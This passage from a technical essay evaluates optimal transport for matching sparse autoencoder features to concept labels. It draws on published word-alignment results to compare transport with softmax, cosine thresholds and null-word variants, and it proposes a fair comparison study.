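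#### Hold back some inputs

A feature unrelated to all 312 attributes will still have a best correlation of about 0.09 on 1,000 independent images. On new images, the expected correlation for the same pair is zero. To test whether matches generalize, we can compute the plan P on one part of the data and a new cost table C′ on the rest, then calculate Σᵢⱼ C′ᵢⱼPᵢⱼ. If this is no lower than the cost of the independent plan on the same new images, nothing in the plan generalizes. Photographs of the same scene or bird should stay on the same side of the split.

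#### Change the concept

The edited images can test whether features respond in line with the transport plan, but we shouldn't expect responses to be proportional to the row shares. For example, a narrow latent may send all its mass to "striped" but be active on only 8 of 80 striped images, so adding stripes to a bird should activate it only about 10% of the time.

In general, suppose that feature i is active on Fᵢ images, concept j applies to Gⱼ images, and the plan gives the concept a share sᵢⱼ of the feature's mass. If that share of the activations were really due to the concept, adding the concept to an image should raise the chance that the feature is active by about

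sᵢⱼFᵢ/Gⱼ.

With frequency weights, this is proportional to the plan's entries down column j. The absolute values are less reliable. At ε = 0.1, feature 1 has 100 activations and a 94% share for "striped", which would mean 94 activations on 80 images. It is therefore better to test whether features with higher predicted responses actually respond more, and to compare their responses with the drift in features that the plan links to other attributes.

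### Does transport do better than simpler matching?

A plan could pass all four tests without being better than a simpler method. The main alternatives differ in what they allow:

| Method | Several features per concept | Features compete for concepts | Avoids redundant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single F1 for each concept | No | No | Not applicable |
| One-to-one assignment | No | Yes | Not applicable |
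| Row softmax | Yes | No | No |
| Greedy groups | Yes | No | Yes |
| Balanced transport | Yes | Yes | No |

Transport adds competition to the softmax, which helps only if a concept really has limited capacity. Each cost describes a single feature-concept pair, so transport can't distinguish features that cover the same images from features that cover different ones. In the example with a broad latent and two narrow ones, "striped" has a cost of 0.33 for the broad latent and 0.39 for each narrow one. The narrow latents work much better together, but that can't be inferred from these costs.

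### Evidence from word alignment

Word alignment is the nearest field that has human reference matches. It links the words of one sentence to their counterparts in a paraphrase or translation. Some datasets distinguish "sure" links, on which several annotators agreed, from "possible" ones. A transport plan for this task has one sentence's words as rows and the other's as columns, with costs based on word embeddings.

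In *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023) compared several kinds of transport on pairs of English sentences. They scaled the costs to run from 0 to 1, set ε to 0.1 and gave all words equal weight. They counted an entry as a link if it exceeded a threshold, chosen separately on validation data by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for sure links, where correctly leaving a word unlinked also counts as a success. The "cosine" column shows the scores from linking all pairs whose cost is below a threshold.

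| Dataset | Words without a partner | Cosine | Balanced, no penalty | Balanced, entropic | Partial, entropic | Unbalanced, entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-RTE | 63.8% | 88.9 | 20.6 | 88.8 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Newsela | 33.3% | 81.3 | 41.4 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Edinburgh++ | 27.4% | 81.5 | 49.0 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| MTRef | 18.7% | 71.7 | 50.4 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| arXiv | 12.8% | 83.3 | 65.6 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
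| Wiki | 8.3% | 87.4 | 66.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.8 |

Balanced transport without an entropy penalty did badly because it has to link every word. The penalty spreads the mass of a word without a partner over many small entries, which the threshold then removes. With the penalty and threshold, balanced transport did clearly worse than partial and unbalanced transport only on MSR-RTE, where most words have no partner.

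Balanced entropic transport beat the cosine threshold by 6 to 7 points on arXiv and Wiki, but was no better on MSR-RTE. Competition between words seems to help most when nearly every word has a partner. Many network features will have no matching concept on the list, so MSR-RTE may be the better guide to how transport would perform on them. Even on arXiv and Wiki, the tool SimAlign scored slightly higher than all the transport methods, at 91.7 and 94.8. It links two words when each is the other's best match, then repeats the step once.

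Links that annotators were less sure of were often harder to recover. Partial transport's score on MSR-RTE fell from 92.2 to 86.4 when these "possible" links counted as well as the "sure" ones. A feature-matching test could also grade pairs as sure or possible, so that a method isn't judged mainly on pairs that people find doubtful.

#### Softmax against transport

Dou and Neubig (2021), in *Word Alignment by Fine-tuning Embeddings on Parallel Corpora*, compared transport with a softmax for linking words between languages. They applied the softmax in both directions and kept links that passed the threshold both times. These are the error rates in per cent with the same embeddings, using the transport cost that did best for each language:

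| Language paired with English | Softmax | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| German | 17.4 | 20.7 |
| French | 5.6 | 15.1 |
| Romanian | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| Japanese | 45.6 | 53.2 |
| Chinese | 18.1 | 29.8 |

The softmax was also about eleven times as fast. Dou and Neubig used a threshold of 0.001 for both methods, which may have put transport at a disadvantage. Each row of a softmax sums to 1, whereas all the entries of a transport plan together sum to 1. For two 25-word sentences, the average entry of a plan is therefore 0.0016, which is high enough to count as a link.

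Such thresholds can't carry over to network features, because the average entry in a plan with 4,096 latents and 312 attributes is less than one millionth. Dividing each entry by the product of its row and column weights makes entries easier to compare between plans, since the result is 1 everywhere in the independent plan.

#### Adding a null word

Later studies support the view that how unmatched words are treated matters most when there are many of them. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) adds a "null" word that can receive any amount of mass, and normally sets its cost to the median of all the costs in the table. The null word is the same idea as a "none" concept whose total weight is not fixed, and the median is one simple way to choose that concept's cost.

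On clean translations in six language pairs, the null word made little difference except for Romanian, where the error rate fell from 0.39 with standard transport to 0.30. It helped more in detecting translations with invented content, where some words have no match in the source. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the average score over 18 translation directions was 79 with the null word and 72 with standard transport. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because Huang and colleagues also used the mass on the null word as evidence of invented content, a signal the other methods lack.

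Partial transport scored only 57 in the same test, although it had done well for Arase and colleagues. One likely reason is that they tuned the matched fraction for their data, while Huang and colleagues fixed it at 0.5.

*Submodular Framework for Structured-Sparse Optimal Transport* (Manupriya, Jawanpuria and colleagues, 2024) shows that an overall score can hide differences in how well methods handle unmatched words. On the sure links of the Wiki dataset, balanced, partial and unbalanced transport had nearly the same overall F1, between 94.2 and 95.0, but their scores for unmatched words alone ranged from 72.5 to 80.1. Transport with a penalty on squared entries, which produces exact zeros, scored only 64.1 overall and 29.4 for unmatched words. Sparse plans are easier to read, but on this task their zeros were often in the wrong places.

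### The missing comparison

Word alignment is probably a favorable case for transport because most words have only one or two partners, so it makes sense to have them compete for matches. In contrast, any number of features can represent the same concept. If transport gains only a few points over simple rules for words, we shouldn't assume it will gain more for features.

No published study appears to have compared transport with these simpler methods on the same table of feature–concept costs. Cao and colleagues had people rate matches, but only matches between latents. The data from Klotz and colleagues would allow most of the comparison. A researcher could take their F1 scores for one SAE and choose up to three latents for each bird attribute with each method: the best single F1, one-to-one assignment, a softmax, greedy groups, and balanced, partial and unbalanced plans. The one-to-one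 methods would supply only one latent per attribute, so the other methods should also be tested with that limit.

The researcher would choose ε, the weights and any thresholds using half of the 43 edited attributes, then compare intervention scores on the other half, with greedy groups as the baseline. For a sample of latents, annotators could also mark sure and possible concepts without seeing any method's matches. Comparing their marks with the rows of the transport plan would test those rows, including whether a latent that splits its mass between two concepts responds to both.
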